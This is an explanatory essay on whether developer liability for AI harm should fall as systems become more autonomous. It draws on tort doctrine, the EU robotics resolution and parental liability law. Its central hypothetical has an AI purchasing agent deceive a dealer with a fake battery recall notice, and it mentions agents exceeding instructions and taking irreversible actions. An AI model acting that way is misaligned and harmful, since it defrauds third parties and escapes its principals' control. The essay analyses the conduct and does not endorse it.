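# Should developer liability shrink as AI systems become more autonomous?

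## The claim and the legal terms needed to test it

The autonomy defense is the argument that a company owes less, or nothing, for harm its AI system causes, because the system itself decided on the harmful act. Autonomy here means the degree to which a system chooses its steps toward a goal without a person directing or approving each one. The defendant is usually the developer, the company that trains the AI system or substantially modifies it. It may also be the deployer, the company or person that puts the system to work and gives it access and tasks. The same company can be both developer and deployer.

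For a long time lawyers and philosophers argued about this using imaginary elevators and robot pets, but now there are real systems to consider. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a user of ordinary commercial developer tools can give one high-level instruction, and the system will start teams of sub-agents to do research, analyse code and handle files. California has passed a statute against the defense, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

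### The argument in premises

The case for shrinking developer liability has a simple core:

1. People are responsible for a harm to the extent that they controlled what caused it.
2. The more autonomous an AI system is, the less its developer controls what it does.
3. So the more autonomous an AI system is, the less responsible its developer is for the harm it causes.

Saying that a developer is less "responsible" for a more autonomous system may mean that the developer deserves less moral blame, that a court applying current law would award less against the developer or nothing, or that legislators and judges should make developers pay less as systems become more autonomous. The argument can succeed on one reading and fail on another. For example, a bottling company that carefully inspects every bottle deserves little blame when one explodes in a customer's hand, but an American court may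 still order it to pay, and whether the court should do so is a separate question.

### A purchasing agent that commits fraud

Suppose a hotel group uses an AI purchasing agent to buy 300 used laptops as cheaply as it can. The agent finds a small dealer who has never dealt with the hotel group or with the agent's developer. It sends the dealer a fabricated recall notice about batteries that catch fire, and the alarmed dealer sells stock worth $90,000 for $40,000. Nobody told the agent to lie, and nobody read the message before it went out. The dealer wants the missing $50,000. (Courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss, in negligence and in product liability alike. That obstacle has nothing to do with autonomy, so leave it aside.)

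A claim of fraud in the strict sense fits these facts poorly, because it requires someone who knew the notice was false and meant to deceive, and no human at either company did. The dealer's lawyer would try other legal claims.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The dealer would have to show that the developer failed to do something a careful developer would have done. Perhaps the developer never tested the agent in simulated bargaining, or saw it invent facts to lower a price in those tests and released it anyway. The hotel group might have been careless in letting the agent write to strangers without anyone checking its messages. In both cases the court judges the company's own conduct, so blaming the agent is not a defense by itself.

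The companies would do better to argue about foreseeability, that is, whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this general kind. Although no one could have predicted a fake battery recall, deception in pursuit of a lower price is much easier to expect, and it gets easier with every published case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that after public incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, harm of that kind falls within what a deployer knows or ought to know. A developer usually knows its own system better than a deployer does, so it could hardly claim to know less. Under this doctrine, a system's reputation for acting on its own can therefore increase what the developer owes. The developer still has a real defense where the harm is of a kind nobody has seen before, and the first victims of such a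 harm may recover nothing in negligence.

A superseding cause is a later act that the law treats as cutting the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a thief breaks into a locked delivery van and runs someone over with it, the van's owner usually owes nothing. The developer in the laptop case would like to argue that its agent's lie was also a superseding cause. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, a student comment in the George Mason Law Review, reports that some scholars do regard AI decisions this way. But courts seldom let a later act cut the link when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If the developer's fault was to release an agent prone to lying, the lie is unlikely to cut the link. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that unpredictable conduct can break the causal link to a particular human, but that legal responsibility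 for machines that fail depends on foreseeable risks and the precautions against them.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. In the United States, the relevant form is mainly product liability, and Shrestha traces an influential argument for it to Justice Traynor's 1944 opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling*. Traynor would have held a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective product that it sold knowing no one would inspect it. Under such a rule, evidence about how carefully the developer tested its agent is mostly irrelevant. The agent's autonomy would be irrelevant too, except that the plaintiff must still show a defect. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, so the part of the negligence argument that concerns foreseeability still applies.

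Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer, such as an employer's liability for an employee. If a human buyer on the hotel group's staff had sent the fake notice to get a better price, the hotel group would very likely have to pay, even though the buyer thought of it alone. Human employees are highly autonomous, and that does not release their employers from liability. But an AI agent is not a person in law, and as Shrestha points out, this makes it hard to treat a company and its AI agent as principal and agent. Present law may therefore have a gap, which comes from the legal status of software and would exist for a fairly simple program as well as for a very autonomous one.

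### Control over the act and control over the risk

The developer did not control the message to the dealer, but it did control whether to build a purchasing agent, what behavior to reward in training, how long to test, whether to release the product, and whether to monitor it afterwards. As a system becomes more autonomous, its developer has less control over each act but still controls most of those earlier and broader decisions.

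The main weakness in the numbered argument is the ambiguity of "control", which must mean the same thing in both premises for the conclusion to follow. If it means control over each act, autonomy does reduce it, but legal responsibility often doesn't depend on that kind of control, since the employer and the bottling company are both liable without it. If it includes the decisions to build, train, release and supervise, responsibility plausibly follows control, but autonomy no longer reduces that control by much.

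The reply is that the wider control can be lost too. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot recall it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the cases of an owner who dies while the agent goes on operating and of people who hide their control behind shell companies. Control may also be shared. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of an agent, so it is hard to blame any one of them. These points are fair, but they support a narrower claim than the original. Shared control is a reason to divide liability among the parties. If anything excuses the developer of a runaway agent, it is that the developer could no longer stop the agent, not that the agent chose its own steps. One can still ask why the developer released something it could not stop.

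### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known philosophical version of the claim. It starts from ordinary machines, where the manufacturer gives the operator control by providing a manual that specifies how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The paper argues that machines that learn disrupt this division of responsibility because their rules of behavior change during use.

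Matthias describes the programmer's loss of control in stages. In a conventional program, people can find and correct any line. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which no one can read directly. With reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the boundary between training and use disappears, and the system cannot work without making mistakes. Finally, an agent that moves about on its own acts out of its maker's sight. In one example, an elevator that has adapted itself to a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, badly harming a business deal. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that, so on Matthias's view it cannot justly be held responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody is responsible.

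This argument is persuasive about blame for a particular act but much weaker about liability, as two footnotes show. In one, Matthias grants that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such elevators without proper warning of their dangers, adding that there may have been no safer system to choose. Holding manufacturers responsible for such sales is a large part of what negligence and product liability are for. In the other, Matthias argues that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, the figure guarantees nothing about a given elevator and so doesn't help assign responsibility. Tort law and insurance do rely on such statistics. A company that knows roughly how often its product will fail, and how badly, knows enough to warn buyers, buy insurance, or keep the product off the market. Matthias also says at the outset that the paper will mostly treat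 moral and legal responsibility together, which is how a sound point about blame becomes a doubtful one about damages. The paper ends with a call to address the gap in moral practice and in legislation, not to excuse manufacturers.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) takes up the problem in war, where the stakes are higher. If an autonomous weapon commits what would ordinarily be a war crime, the candidates for responsibility are the people who designed it, the officer who sent it and the machine itself. Sparrow finds none of them satisfactory. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?*, an essay on the paper, highlights its comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that no commander dictates but are too immature to be blamed for them. It seems that an agent can be independent enough to complicate our judgment of whoever sent it, but not developed enough to be held responsible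 in that person's place.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and with these weapons no one can. A developer who argues that autonomy should reduce its liability accepts most of the same reasoning without drawing the conclusion. If nobody can be held responsible for what a system does, that may be a reason not to release it.

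Shrestha offers something closer to a working legal rule. The comment separates "automated" AI, which follows instructions that people wrote, from "autonomous" AI, which learns and exercises its own judgment. Ordinary tort law would cover the automated kind. For harm from a system's independent judgment, a court would weigh four things:

- whether the manufacturer or the user could foresee the harm
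- what precautions each of them took
- how long the system had trained and worked under each one's control
- what risks the local setting and the industry accept

In Shrestha's example, a hospital's AI physician gives a coma patient a fatal overdose after twenty years of good service. Most of the factors count against the hospital. If the death had come a few weeks after delivery, the time factor would have counted against the manufacturer. The court could also find both liable, or neither if the evidence is insufficient.

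This test gives both companies a reason to be careful, and Shrestha argues that strict liability on one party alone would let the other be careless. But the test also creates a partial autonomy defense. A manufacturer facing a strict product claim gains by proving that the system used its own judgment, because the manufacturer is then judged on foreseeability and precautions and may avoid liability. Shrestha accepted the added uncertainty partly because autonomous cases were rare when the comment appeared. If a system counts as autonomous when its behavior was learned rather than coded, the exception would cover nearly every AI agent on sale in 2026.

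### The European Parliament changes its mind

The European Union came close to writing the claim into an official recommendation. On 31 May 2016 Mady Delvaux, who led the work for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, put forward the draft report *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Paragraph 28 would have made liability depend on a robot's instructions and its autonomy. The more a robot could learn or act by itself, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". But the same sentence also said that the longer a robot's "education" had lasted, the more responsibility its "teacher" should bear.

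The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017, omits the draft's clause that other parties should bear less responsibility as a robot becomes more autonomous. Under the final text, the trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's learning capability, autonomy and length of training. The Parliament added that, at least for the present, a human and not a robot must be responsible.

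The change favoured strict rules only in part. Delvaux's draft had called for strict liability as the general rule, but the final text only asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach focused on whoever can minimise the risk. Both versions also say that skills a robot gains from training should not be confused with skills it gains strictly by self-learning, so a trainer could still have argued that the robot had learned a harmful behaviour by itself.

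Both versions define autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. In RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a law scholar who later signed a protest against the resolution asked how a robot could be free of outside influence when somebody had to build it. The European Parliament had already partly answered this. Its resolution adds that a robot's degree of autonomy depends on how sophisticated its designers made its interaction with its environment, so on this view autonomy is a feature the developer chose.

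The resolution's "electronic person" proposal drew the most attention. The Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots themselves responsible for making good the damage they caused. A corporation is a legal person in roughly this sense, because it can owe money in its own name. But a robot owns nothing unless somebody funds it, and the Parliament listed insurance and compensation funds as separate options. In the laptop dealer example, if the purchasing agent were the only defendant and its fund held $15,000, the dealer would bear the other $35,000 of the loss.

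In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission against the idea. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed it by mid-April, and by June the number had reached 257, according to the RENFORCE Blog. The signatories denied that self-learning robots made it impossible to hold people liable. They thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do and based its view of them on science fiction. They also argued, in passages that Gizmodo quotes, that neither existing model of personhood fits, because a robot with the legal status of a human would acquire human rights, and one with the status of a company would need humans behind it to represent and direct it.

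The complaint that machines were overrated is less convincing now, given what AI agents can do in 2026. The point about companies remains stronger because it raises the question of who backs the robot and with how much money. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed, told Gizmodo that personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". She added that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible.

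### What to ask of each case

Darling's cat example suggests a way to test the claim. Courts and legislatures have long had to decide who pays when a child, animal, contractor or subsidiary causes harm that the person or company answerable for them did not choose. In each case, it helps to ask who could have prevented the harm. In the laptop case, the developer could have prevented it through training and testing, and the hotel group could have done so by having someone read the agent's messages, while the dealer could have done little.

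A defendant who cannot pay the damages a court would award is called judgment-proof. The threat of damages does little to make such a defendant careful, and an AI agent with no assets is the extreme case.

When the law lowers one party's liability, that liability can either move to someone else or disappear. If the laptop developer pays less because the hotel group pays more, the dealer is no worse off, and the change may be sensible if the hotel group was better placed to catch the lie. If no one makes up the difference, the dealer bears that part of the loss, in effect insuring the developer without being paid for it.

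## How parents' legal responsibility changes as a child grows up

Parents' legal responsibility for their children is the best precedent for the autonomy defense. A mother may have to pay when her six-year-old throws a stone through a neighbor's window, but she will rarely owe anything when her thirty-year-old son does it. Courts expect less of parents as their children become more independent. A developer could argue that an AI agent that plans its own work for days is more like the grown son, and that the developer's liability should fall in the same way.

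### The common-law rule

In common-law countries, parents are not vicariously liable for their children in the way that employers are for employees. A treatise quoted in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dortman v. Lester* describes the parent's position as "liability for his own wrong". This remains the basic rule, although many American states have added statutes that make parents pay limited sums without proof of fault, and prosecutors have won convictions against parents after school shootings.

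The parent's wrong is usually negligent supervision, which means failing to take reasonable care to control someone whom one has a duty and the ability to control. American courts often start from section 316 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 316 a parent must take reasonable care to stop a minor child from intentionally harming others, or from creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm to them, if the parent:

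- knows or has reason to know that he or she is able to control the child, and
- knows or should know that control is necessary and that there is an opportunity for it.

The victim must also show that the parent's carelessness caused the harm. According to *The Historical, Jurisprudential, and Empirical Wisdom of Parental Responsibility Laws* (Brank and Scott, 2012), this is hard to prove because the victim has to connect the injury to something the parent did or failed to do, not only to the child's act.

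Section 316 expressly covers harm that the child intends, so the child's decision to hurt someone does not release the parent, whose duty was to guard against such harm. This rules out the simplest autonomy defense, that the agent's choice is itself an excuse. A child's independence can still help the parent indirectly, because it affects what the parent could have known and done.

### Parents who lost and parents who won

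In *Nieuwendorp v. American Family Insurance* (1995), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the parents of Jason Hein, a boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who had begun kicking and biting in first grade. A prescribed drug, Dexedrine, improved his behavior, but his parents worried about side effects and stopped giving it to him after April 1989. They did not ask a doctor what might happen, look into other treatments or tell the school. That October, when Jason was in fourth grade, he refused to cooperate in class. His special education teacher, Judy Nieuwendorp, was taking him downstairs with an aide when he grabbed her hair so hard that she fell. She herniated a disc in her neck and needed surgery. A jury put 55% of the fault on the parents, 31% on the teacher and 14% on Jason.

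Jason's parents were able to influence his behavior. They had done so with the drug, and the following year, after the school called his mother in, she worked with him and his behavior improved without medication. They knew about the diagnosis and the earlier trouble, so they should have known that he might need control, and they had months in which to call the school. Causation was harder to prove. An appeals court had thrown out the verdict as speculative because nobody could be sure that a warning would have prevented the injury. One psychologist testified that Dexedrine would probably have controlled the classroom behavior that led to the incident. Another thought that the incident would very likely have happened anyway because of how the teacher removed Jason from class, but he criticized the parents for telling no one.

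The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that the jury had enough evidence and restored the verdict. The parents were negligent because they had not learned about the consequences of stopping the drug or the alternatives, and had left the school unprepared. The court accepted that stopping the drug was not negligent in itself.

A software developer could easily make much the same mistake as Jason's parents. Suppose the developer of the hotel group's purchasing agent removes a filter against false claims because it also blocks many honest messages. Removing the filter may be reasonable, but the developer makes a mistake if it doesn't tell the hotel group, which would otherwise have had an employee check the messages. Arguing that the agent chose to lie would not help the developer much, since the jury blamed Jason too and still put most of the fault on his parents.

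In *Dinsmore-Poff v. Alvord* (1999), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the parents of a much older boy, Brian Hall. Hall had been violent since early childhood, and at 15 he shot another boy in the hand with a stolen pistol. Twenty-one months later, he murdered Mickey Dinsmore with a stolen gun after an argument between people in two cars. Dinsmore's mother argued that Hall's mother and stepfather, Tina and Louis Alvord, should have enforced a curfew and regularly searched his belongings for weapons.

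The Alvords plainly knew that Hall could be dangerous. But they had put him in many treatment programs, cooperated with his probation officer and seen him finish probation early with no reports of violence. They learned only after the murder that he had helped beat another boy at a Halloween party. The court held that general knowledge of past misconduct is "necessary but not sufficient". The victim's family also had to show that the parents had reason to know, with some specificity, of a present need and opportunity to prevent imminent harm. Without that requirement, a victim could almost always suggest some stricter discipline that might have worked, and the parents of a violent child would become "insurers and prison wardens" until he turned 18.

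Hall's age mattered to this result. The judges contrasted him with a nine-year-old in an earlier California case, who kept throwing rocks after his mother had made him write out many times that he would stop. A jury could have found that mother liable, because keeping a small boy from throwing rocks is much easier than keeping a 17-year-old from secretly carrying a stolen gun. They also relied on a North Carolina case about a 17-year-old who left home late at night and raped a woman. The court there thought that his father could have done little more, short of guarding him 24 hours a day. (The Alaska judges applied section 316 because both sides had agreed to it, and left open whether Alaska should adopt it. Three other state supreme courts had refused to, in cases about teenagers and serious crimes.)

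A developer would much rather cite the Alaska decision than the other one. If the Alaska rule applied to the laptop dealer's claim, the dealer would need evidence that the developer had reason to expect a lie at about that time. Evidence that the developer knew its agents sometimes lied would not be enough.

But the rule makes sense because closer supervision would have required too much of the Alvords. No parent can watch a teenager around the clock, and it would be cruel to try. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers, however, can have software check every outgoing message. Such monitoring costs money, raises false alarms and may intrude on customers' privacy, so a court might reasonably require less of it. The developer would have to show that these problems were real, and could not do so just by showing that the agent was autonomous.

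Scale also makes an agent's overall behavior easier to predict. If an agent lies in one out of every 100,000 negotiations and conducts 10 million in a year, its developer should expect about 100 lies. The developer cannot tell which dealers will be lied to, but it can predict the year's total far better than the Alvords could predict what their son would do on a given night.

### The duty ends when control ends

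Section 41 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* has since replaced section 316 and bases the duty on special relationships, including the one between parents and dependent children. According to the official comment, as set out in the California Court of Appeal's *K.G. v. S.B.* (2020), parents owe the duty because they raise and control their children, and because some children cannot understand or manage appropriate conduct. The duty changes as adolescents gain independence, and it ends when children reach adulthood or are no longer dependent.

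In the California case, a father paid for his adult son's housing and living expenses and let him use a car. He knew the son was an addict and took drugs with his girlfriend, and her parents warned him that someone was going to die if he kept paying. After the girlfriend died from methamphetamine, a lawsuit on behalf of her young son sought damages from the father. The court dismissed the claim against him. "The key issue is control," the judges wrote, and paying the adult son's bills gave the father no control over that son's behavior. They also doubted that cutting off the money would have prevented the death.

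Other American courts agree. The South Dakota Supreme Court held in *Koenig v. London* that a mother had no duty to control her adult son, who shot a highway patrol officer. A Vermont trial court found in *Burke v. Wilson* that parents have no special relationship with their adult children, even when they house and support them.

These decisions would help a developer that had lost the power to change or stop its system, but they would help a company that runs its own model much less. Such a company can retrain the model and suspend any copy that misbehaves, whereas the California father could not directly change his son's habits or lawfully lock him up.

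### Dutch, German and French law

Continental European countries set out their rules in civil codes, some of which give exact ages. Under article 6:164 of the Dutch Civil Code, a child under 14 is not liable in tort. Article 6:169 instead makes the parents strictly liable for what the child did, but not for the child's failure to act. At 14 and 15 the child is liable, and so are the parents unless they show they were not to blame for failing to prevent the act. From 16 the child alone is liable, unless the parents committed a wrong of their own.

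In a Dutch Senate debate recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verruiming aansprakelijkheid voor minderjarigen* (2013), Senator Franken explained the history of the middle stage. The legislators who wrote the present code had rejected strict liability up to 16 because they thought parents could not keep a 14- or 15-year-old under constant close supervision. They also wanted the risk to remain insurable, given how many property and violent crimes that age group committed.

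The Raad van State (2010), the council that advises on Dutch legislation, traces strict liability partly to parents' authority over a young child and their influence on the child's behavior. Reasonable supervision also means leaving the child some freedom, which creates risks that outsiders should not, in principle, have to bear. On this view, a child's independence is a reason for the parents to pay, even though they were right to allow it. The same argument could apply to a developer that lets its AI agent negotiate with a laptop dealer without approval. The freedom may be useful and the developer may have been careful, but the dealer never agreed to bear the risk.

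German law bases parents' liability on fault throughout childhood. Under section 832 of the German Civil Code, parents must pay for harm that their child unlawfully causes unless they prove that they supervised the child properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. How much supervision they owe depends on the child's age and character. In its 2012 "Morpheus" ruling, the Federal Court of Justice rejected record companies' claims against the parents of a 13-year-old who had illegally shared music over their internet connection. The court held that parents of a normally developed 13-year-old who generally obeys them do enough by teaching him that illegal file-sharing is wrong and forbidding it. They need not inspect his computer or monitor what he does online unless they have concrete signs that he is disobeying. This defense would not have been available under Dutch law, because the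 boy was under 14.

French law is stricter on parents. In the *Bertrand* case of 1997, a 12-year-old cyclist had collided with a motorcyclist while away from his parents. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, held that the parents were liable whether or not they had supervised him well. Their only defences were force majeure, meaning an event they could neither foresee nor resist, and the victim's own fault. Coşkun Çörüz, a Dutch member of parliament, told the Raad van State that French courts very seldom accept force majeure in such cases.

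In June 2024 the full bench of the same court ruled on the case of a boy who had set fires and lived with his mother after his parents' divorce. It held that separated parents who share parental authority are both liable, even if the child lives with only one of them, unless a court or public authority has placed the child with someone else. A law of June 2025 wrote this rule into the French Civil Code. Parents' liability in France thus depends on their legal authority over the child, rather than on whether they supervised the child as they should have, as in Germany. By analogy with the French rule, a developer that cannot see what its agent does in a customer's office could still have to pay, because it keeps authority over the model.

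| System | Age | Parent's liability | Child's own liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Under 14 | Strict, for acts but not failures to act | None |
| Netherlands | 14–15 | Presumed fault, which the parent can disprove | Liable |
| Netherlands | 16–17 | Only for the parent's own wrong | Liable |
| Germany | Under 7 | Presumed fault in supervision | None, with a rare exception for fairness |
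| Germany | 7–17 | Presumed fault, but the parent owes less supervision as the child matures | Liable if mature enough to understand their responsibility; before 10, not for most traffic accidents |
| France | Under 18 | Strict | Can be liable at any age |
| United States (common law) | Under 18 | Only for negligent supervision, which is harder to prove for older children | Can be liable, with allowance for age; rules vary by state |
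| All four | 18 and over | Generally none | Fully liable |

### Does the parent pay less because the child can pay?

In the Dutch rows, victims can sue a child from age 14, and the parents' liability weakens at the same age. Perhaps parents owe less because victims can now sue someone else who can pay damages, suffer punishment and learn from both. If so, the child's autonomy matters mainly because it means there is another person to hold responsible.

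The rest of the table supports only part of this. A French child can be liable at any age, yet the parents remain strictly liable until the child turns 18. A German child can be liable from age seven, but the parents must still justify their supervision until the child turns 18. It seems that parents are released only once the child can be liable and they have lost much of their control. Dutch legislators justified the middle stage in terms of supervision and insurance, and said little about whether the child could pay.

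These systems also don't guarantee that somebody will pay. If a German five-year-old breaks a shop window despite proper supervision, the shopkeeper usually bears the loss. In the Netherlands, neither parent nor child is liable when a child under 14 causes harm by failing to act. A developer could fairly cite these gaps as evidence that the law sometimes leaves innocent victims uncompensated. But societies need people to raise children, and few people do it for money. It is harder to see why strangers should subsidize a commercial product by bearing the losses it causes.

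Even when victims can sue a child, they may never collect. Çörüz introduced a bill to make Dutch parents strictly liable until their children turned 18, because he believed teenage vandals seldom had money and their victims usually bore the loss. The Raad van State pointed out that a victim can obtain a judgment and enforce it years later, once the offender has income. Çörüz answered that by then the claim might have expired or the offender might have moved. The council also objected that parents no longer have much direct influence over 16- and 17-year-olds, and that an unpaid loss does not by itself justify holding parents strictly liable.

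Senator Beuving of the Labour Party raised a related objection, that parents who had brought up and supervised their child excellently would still have to pay if the child caused harm. She asked why the bill abolished the parents' excuse instead of tightening it, if the problem was that judges accepted it too easily. The bill never became law, so the Dutch code still protects careful parents, at some cost to victims.

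The rule for 14- and 15-year-olds, which presumes that the parents were at fault, may be more useful for AI than either extreme. A dealer who has to prove carelessness will struggle, because the developer holds the test results and logs. If the law presumed fault, the developer would have to produce them, and it could still win if they showed that it had acted as a careful company would.

### Can an AI system be the new defendant?

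An AI agent is a much worse defendant than a 16-year-old. A 16-year-old who can't pay damages now may get a job in a few years and start paying off the debt, but the purchasing agent would not, even if legislators made it a legal person.

Punishing the model is not much more promising. A court might order a model's deletion, but it is unclear whether that threat would make other models behave more carefully. The lost revenue would certainly matter to the developer, though.

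Teaching is harder to dismiss as a reason to hold an AI system itself liable. Training can change how a model behaves, and an agent with lasting memory may avoid repeating a mistake after being corrected. In that respect, AI systems resemble teenagers more than ordinary machines do. But a teenager who has to pay for a wrecked bus shelter can learn from it on their own, while a judgment against an AI purchasing agent would change its conduct only if somebody retrained it, gave it new instructions or let it remember what had happened. The developer makes many of those choices, so the developer needs a reason to make them well.

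The deployer, here the hotel group, is a more plausible new defendant. It has assets, can change how it works, and may know more than the developer about what its agent is doing. In the Wisconsin case, the jury put nearly a third of the fault on the teacher who was handling Jason at the time. A court could similarly reduce the developer's share if the hotel group had been careless.

### How developers differ from parents

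Several differences suggest that developers should owe more than parents do. Developers design their systems, choose their abilities from a range of options, sell their services and can test a thousand copies in simulation before releasing one. Parents do none of this with a child. Developers also choose when to release a system and can often withdraw it, whereas parents lose their legal authority when a child turns eighteen, whether or not the child is ready.

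The sponsor of the Dutch bill argued, in a reply published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that holding parents liable until 18 matches the responsibilities the law already gives them, since minors in principle cannot marry without their parents' consent, drive on their own or vote. Senators had good reason to doubt that this was fair to parents of a 17-year-old, who may have formal authority but little real influence. The argument fits developers rather well because they often have both. A developer that still decides which tools its agent may use and how much it may spend has given the agent little of the independence that a child gains by growing up.

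Other differences favor the developer. A parent usually lives with the child, knows the child's moods and has only two or three children to watch. A developer may have millions of copies of a model working in offices it never sees and following instructions from customers it has never met, some of whom will try to make the model misbehave. The developer may have no more control over a downloaded copy than the California father had over his son.

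Developers' liability is also harder to insure than parents'. Franken told the Eerste Kamer that more than 95% of Dutch families have personal liability insurance, so the cost of strict liability for young children falls largely on insurers. Insurers can spread that cost because children cause damage independently of one another. A flaw in an AI model, however, can appear in every copy at once, and an insurer might face thousands of claims in a week. Strict liability could therefore ruin a small developer, which may justify a cap on damages or some public insurance. The risk of simultaneous losses does not justify reducing liability as systems become more autonomous, because a faulty update to a simple program with no autonomy can also cause losses everywhere at once.

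## American parental liability statutes and whether they reduce youth crime

Under the common law, American parents who supervise their children with reasonable care are not liable for harm the children cause. Legislators have been adding to parents' liability since the nineteenth century. Brank and Scott sort the resulting laws into civil statutes that make parents pay victims, criminal statutes against "contributing to the delinquency of a minor", and "parental involvement" laws, under which parents may have to attend hearings, take classes or pay fines after a child breaks the law. Very few researchers have tested whether these laws reduce youth crime. Evidence that they do would be some reason to expect developers to prevent more harm if they had to pay for what their AI systems chose to do.

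### Civil statutes and their caps

Hawaii, then a kingdom, passed the first civil parental liability statute in 1846, according to OJJDP's *Parental Responsibility Laws*, a 1990s report from the juvenile justice office of the US Justice Department. The statute remains one of the broadest because it covers negligent as well as intentional wrongs and sets no limit on what parents may have to pay. At the time of the report, only New Hampshire and New York lacked a civil statute. The University of Florida's *UF study* (2005) reports that every state had one by then.

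Most of these statutes apply only when a minor causes harm on purpose, and they cap what the victim can collect from the parents. Idaho's cap is $2,500. OJJDP put the average at $4,100, although Florida, Louisiana, Massachusetts and New Jersey had no cap. The psychologist Eve Brank, co-author of the 2012 review, told the University of Florida that victims are "not going to get fully compensated" but have "a very easy case to prove".

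Section 1714.1 of the California Civil Code, which dates from 1955, is a fairly generous example. When a minor's willful misconduct injures a person or damages property, the parent or guardian with custody and control is jointly liable with the minor, so the victim can collect from either. Legislators capped the parent's liability at $25,000 for each wrong, but California adjusts the cap for inflation, and it has roughly doubled since then. For injuries to a person, the parent owes only medical, dental and hospital costs.

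Suppose a 15-year-old deliberately breaks a classmate's jaw. Treatment costs $18,000, and a court values the pain at another $40,000. Under the statute, the parents owe the $18,000 even if they supervised their son perfectly, but he alone owes the $40,000. The classmate can recover that from the parents too only by proving negligent supervision, a common-law claim that the statute leaves in place.

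If the boy had broken the jaw by accident, his parents would owe the classmate nothing under the statute. Careful parents are therefore liable because their child chose to do wrong, whereas the autonomy defense would release developers because their system made its own decision. The cap gives some relief to parents who did nothing wrong, but it is the same for a child of 7 and a child of 17. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for victims of AI agents. The laptop dealer might collect a limited sum from the developer without proving carelessness, but would have to prove it to collect the rest of the $50,000.

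### Corley v. Lewless

In *Corley v. Lewless* (1971), the Supreme Court of Georgia struck down a statute that made parents liable without limit for their minor children's willful torts. The court held that making people pay only because they were parents, with no fault of their own, denied them due process. It distinguished other states' capped statutes, which it saw as meant to control delinquency rather than to compensate victims in full. Georgia's legislature then passed a capped statute whose declared purpose was to control delinquency, and the court upheld it in the early 1980s.

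Most courts have been more willing than Georgia's to let legislatures make parents compensate victims. Brank and Scott cite a 1981 New Jersey decision as a sign that even unlimited liability may be constitutional. In a 2005 Michigan case, *In re McEvoy*, parents had to pay more than $700,000 in restitution after their son vandalized a high school and set several fires in it. The parents argued that the law punished them without fault. The court answered that the law applied only to parents who had supervisory responsibility for the child at the time, so even this payment depended on the parents' control over their son.

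*Corley* would probably not help an AI developer much, because American courts have held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since the 1960s, and manufacturers can raise their prices to cover the risk. In Georgia, a low cap on damages helped make the parental liability law constitutional because it suggested that the aim was to deter, but a low cap also weakens the threat to parents.

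### Punishing parents

In 1903, Colorado made it a crime to contribute to the delinquency of a minor, and by the mid-1990s the Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention counted at least 42 states with similar statutes. Most punish a parent's own bad conduct. In Mississippi, for example, a parent whose willful act or neglect of duty contributes to a child's delinquency can get a year in jail.

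California went further in 1988 by making it a crime for parents not to exercise "reasonable care, supervision, protection, and control". The first woman charged was Gloria Williams, whose 12-year-old son was a suspect in a gang rape. Police found photographs of her posing with gang members and of her four-year-old pointing a pistol at the camera. Prosecutors dropped the case when they learned she had taken a parenting course two months earlier. A taxpayers' lawsuit then challenged the law as too vague, but the Supreme Court of California upheld it in 1993, reasoning that a precise legal definition of perfect parenting would be inflexible and impractical. Courts in Connecticut, Louisiana, Oregon and Wyoming have struck down other statutes of this kind for vagueness.

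Some towns and cities have their own ordinances. One in St. Clair Shores, Michigan, required parents to exercise reasonable control over their children, and in May 1996 Susan and Anthony Provenzino became the first people to stand trial under it. Their 16-year-old son Alex had committed burglary, used and sold marijuana, and once attacked his father with a golf club. The Provenzinos had supported his release from custody the previous fall because they feared that others held there for more violent crimes would mistreat him. A jury convicted them after 15 minutes of deliberation. The court fined them $100 each and ordered them to pay another $1,000 in fees.

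Judges have objected most to ordinances that presume the parents' fault. An ordinance in Trenton, New Jersey, presumed that parents had allowed their child to break the public peace if a court found twice in one year that the child had done so. A New Jersey court struck this down in 1976 because the causes of juvenile misconduct are "complex and imperfectly understood". In 2010, the Supreme Court of Iowa threw out a similar presumption in a Davenport ordinance but let the rest of the ordinance stand. The case involved a divorced mother whose son was stronger than she was.

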